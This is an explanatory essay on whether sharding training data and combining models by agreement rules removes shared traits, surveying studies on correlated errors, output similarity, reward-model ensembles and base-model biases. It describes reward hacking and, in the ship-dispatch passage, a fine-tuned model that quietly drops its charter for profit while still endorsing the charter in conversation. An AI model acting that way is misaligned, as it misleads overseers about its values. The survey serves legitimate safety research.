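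Language models don't converge as completely. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared next-token probabilities in models that differed only in their random seed. Only the larger models became more alike again late in training. The models agreed more on frequent words and function words, such as "the", than on rare words and content words. A preference for a brand or a political party shows mainly in content words, so its strength may vary between shard models even if they all have it.

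Models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered incorrectly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different developers.

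Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since certain wrong answers would tempt anyone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that such options often caused the shared mistakes it found. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

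Accurate models also agree often simply because they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the measure

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. By this measure too, models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The problem may therefore get worse as models improve.

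It is tempting to think that mixing developers solves this. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested the idea on 15 open models from five families. They measured how often two models both accept the same false claim, which is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose both rates are 20%. Independent models would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within families, the rate is 9.8%. With 0.26, the average across families, it is 8.2%.

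In their data the benefit was smaller still. Using one kind of classifier to read the models' judgments from internal activations, they found a rate of 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind, the rate was slightly higher across families. Differences in accuracy between the models mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

Correlation also limits what a developer gains by adding models. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models used as judges had an average error correlation of 0.391 and were all wrong on 5.1% of items. The usual formula for the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth is

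n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

which gives 2.2 for the nine judges. At the same correlation, 20 judges would be worth 2.4 votes, and no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) draws a similar limit from 67 models. If every model fails on some share of the questions, choosing among their answers can't bring accuracy above the remaining share.

### Similar answers to open questions

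Mistakes on tests are only indirect evidence about dispositions, which show mostly when a question has no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models from several developers and used an embedding model to score how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

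These scores are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that two answers to the same prompt typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even if they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. The original study also had no human answers for comparison. A smaller effect remains, since pairs of answers in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be repeating a human habit.

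Two other studies did include people. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and to many different models, and the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports the same in every language it covers, with an average similarity of 0.750 between different models and 0.857 between answers from a single model. Switching models therefore brings some variety, but less than asking different people. All this suggests that many habits of present-day models would survive if a developer combined the models using a rule based on agreement.

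### Reward models that make the same mistakes

Researchers encountered this problem earlier with reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model can learn to get high scores for poor answers by exploiting the reward model's errors, which is called reward hacking. One possible remedy is to combine several reward models in the hope that they make different errors.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this with models that were small even for the time. They pretrained five copies of a model with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times. The pretraining seed determined each copy's starting weights and its sample of a web corpus. When a single reward model picked the best of several candidate summaries, its pick beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. Using five reward models with the same pretraining raised this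 to 87.3%, and using five with different pretraining raised it to 90%.

But all five reward models shared some errors. Models trained against the combined scores started writing about half of their answers as lists, while lists made up about 8% of the answers in the human preference data. In another task, summaries doubled in length. Every reward model rewarded these habits, so combining the scores did not discourage them. Taking the lowest of the five scores, which resembles the minimum rule, did worse overall than taking the mean or the median.

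Later theory explains the pattern. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models' errors are unbiased, the loss those errors cause shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models, so going from five reward models to 20 would halve it. An error that all the models share doesn't shrink as more models are added.

### How one source gets into every shard

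One source can also give every shard the same trait, because the labels a developer uses to divide the data, such as website or vendor, don't always identify who wrote the text. Many websites and vendors use the same popular AI model to write text. Newspapers print the same news agency reports. A company or a government can run dozens of websites that look unrelated.

Sharding by website gives little protection once text by a given AI model is common. Suppose there are ten shards of 100 websites each, and one website in 20 publishes such text. The chance that a given shard contains none of these websites is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the chance that at least one of the ten shards is free of them is only about 6%. If only one website in 100 published such text, at least one shard would almost certainly be free of it. These figures cover only exposure, and a few pages of AI text may not be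 enough to pass on a trait.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the similarity between models comes from this. Jiang and colleagues name shared data sources and contamination with synthetic data as possible causes, but they couldn't test either because most developers don't disclose their training data. Models from different companies may also have an undisclosed connection. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and they knew of no public statement linking the two.

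Copies of a copyrighted work can also end up in every shard, but the developer can tell from the matching text which documents belong together. A search for repeated text could miss a rewritten agency report, but the developer at least knows what to search for.

A recurring attitude has no fixed text for software to match. Someone has to name the attitude before software can look for it, and decide how much of it a document must contain to count. Similarity scores, which could group documents by meaning, are a poor guide to attitude. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these scores depend so strongly on shared topic that they are only modestly good at telling whether two answers express the same idea. An essay for a tax cut and an essay against it could easily get a high similarity score.

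Grouping would be difficult even with a perfect detector, because one document can express an opinion about taxes, a fondness for a brand and a gloomy view of AI. If a developer put all documents that share any attitude into the same shard, the groups would soon merge into one that contained most of the data. Isolating a single attitude can also cause a model to lose knowledge. The text that Tice and colleagues removed would nearly fill one of ten equal shards. One model would then be trained on little except AI and the other nine on almost nothing about it, so a rule based on agreement would suppress much of the knowledge about AI along with the attitude.

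### What the shared base model contributes

Most of the methods described so far divide only the fine-tuning data, so every shard model starts with the traits of the shared base model. Let b be the base model's probability for an answer, and let cᵢ be the factor by which fine-tuning on shard i changes it. The minimum rule gives

p(y | x) = b(y | x) × min{c₁(y | x), …, cₙ(y | x)} / Z

The base model's probability is a common factor, so the rule compares only the changes from it. The same is true of the geometric rule and averaging. If no source changes the odds between two answers, the combined model keeps the base model's odds exactly.

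Fine-tuning often leaves such traits in place. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two base models, each separately on its own usual instruction data and on the other's. The patterns of bias depended more on the base model than on the fine-tuning data, and changing the random seed made only a small difference. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that models' patterns of refusal correlated at 0.984 if they shared a base model, 0.811 if they shared only the pretraining data and 0.779 if they shared neither.

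Values can persist in the same way. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models built on Meta's Llama favored words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love". The base models already differed in this way, and the difference remained after both kinds of reward model were trained on the same preference data. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. With reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, even 100,000 pairs did not close the gap.

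Sharding could make these values harder to correct. By that estimate, 200,000 preference pairs are enough to bring Llama and Gemma closer together, but dividing them among four shards would leave each model with only 50,000. Each shard model might then keep more of the base model's values than a single model trained on all the data would, and the combined model would keep the values they share.

A small number of fine-tuning examples can also largely override a trait from pretraining. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter for dispatching merchant ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit favored the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples,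 or 2%, with ones that favored profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

### Shared traits worth keeping

A rule that removed whatever all the shard models have in common would do much more harm than the faults it was meant to remove. The models share grammar, arithmetic and knowledge of the world, and hopefully also honesty and a reluctance to help with crimes. The probabilities don't indicate which shared traits are faults. Accurate models agree more, even in their mistakes, which suggests that competence and shared faults may partly come from the same training.

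The same objection applies to Egan and colleagues' method, which removes the most consistent change across fine-tuned copies. They tested it on copies that had each learned a different task. If all the sources taught the same skill, that skill would probably be part of the consistent change, and removing the change would damage the skill.

Deleting a shared theme from the data isn't clearly the best remedy either. In the pretraining experiment, removing discussion of AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, while keeping it and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate to 9%. The good disposition learned from those documents is useful only if it lasts, and combining the models by a rule based on agreement among shards could help preserve it.

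The ship experiment can illustrate this, although nobody has combined models in that setting. Suppose five vendors each supply the fine-tuning data for one model, and only the fifth vendor's data include the examples that favor profit. The first four models follow the charter 90% of the time and the fifth follows it 13% of the time. Otherwise, they make the profitable choice. The minimum rule then follows the charter 57% of the time. A quorum of four follows it 90% of the time, the same as if the fifth vendor's examples didn't exist. The result would be the same if the charter were harmful and those examples were the only ones that corrected it.
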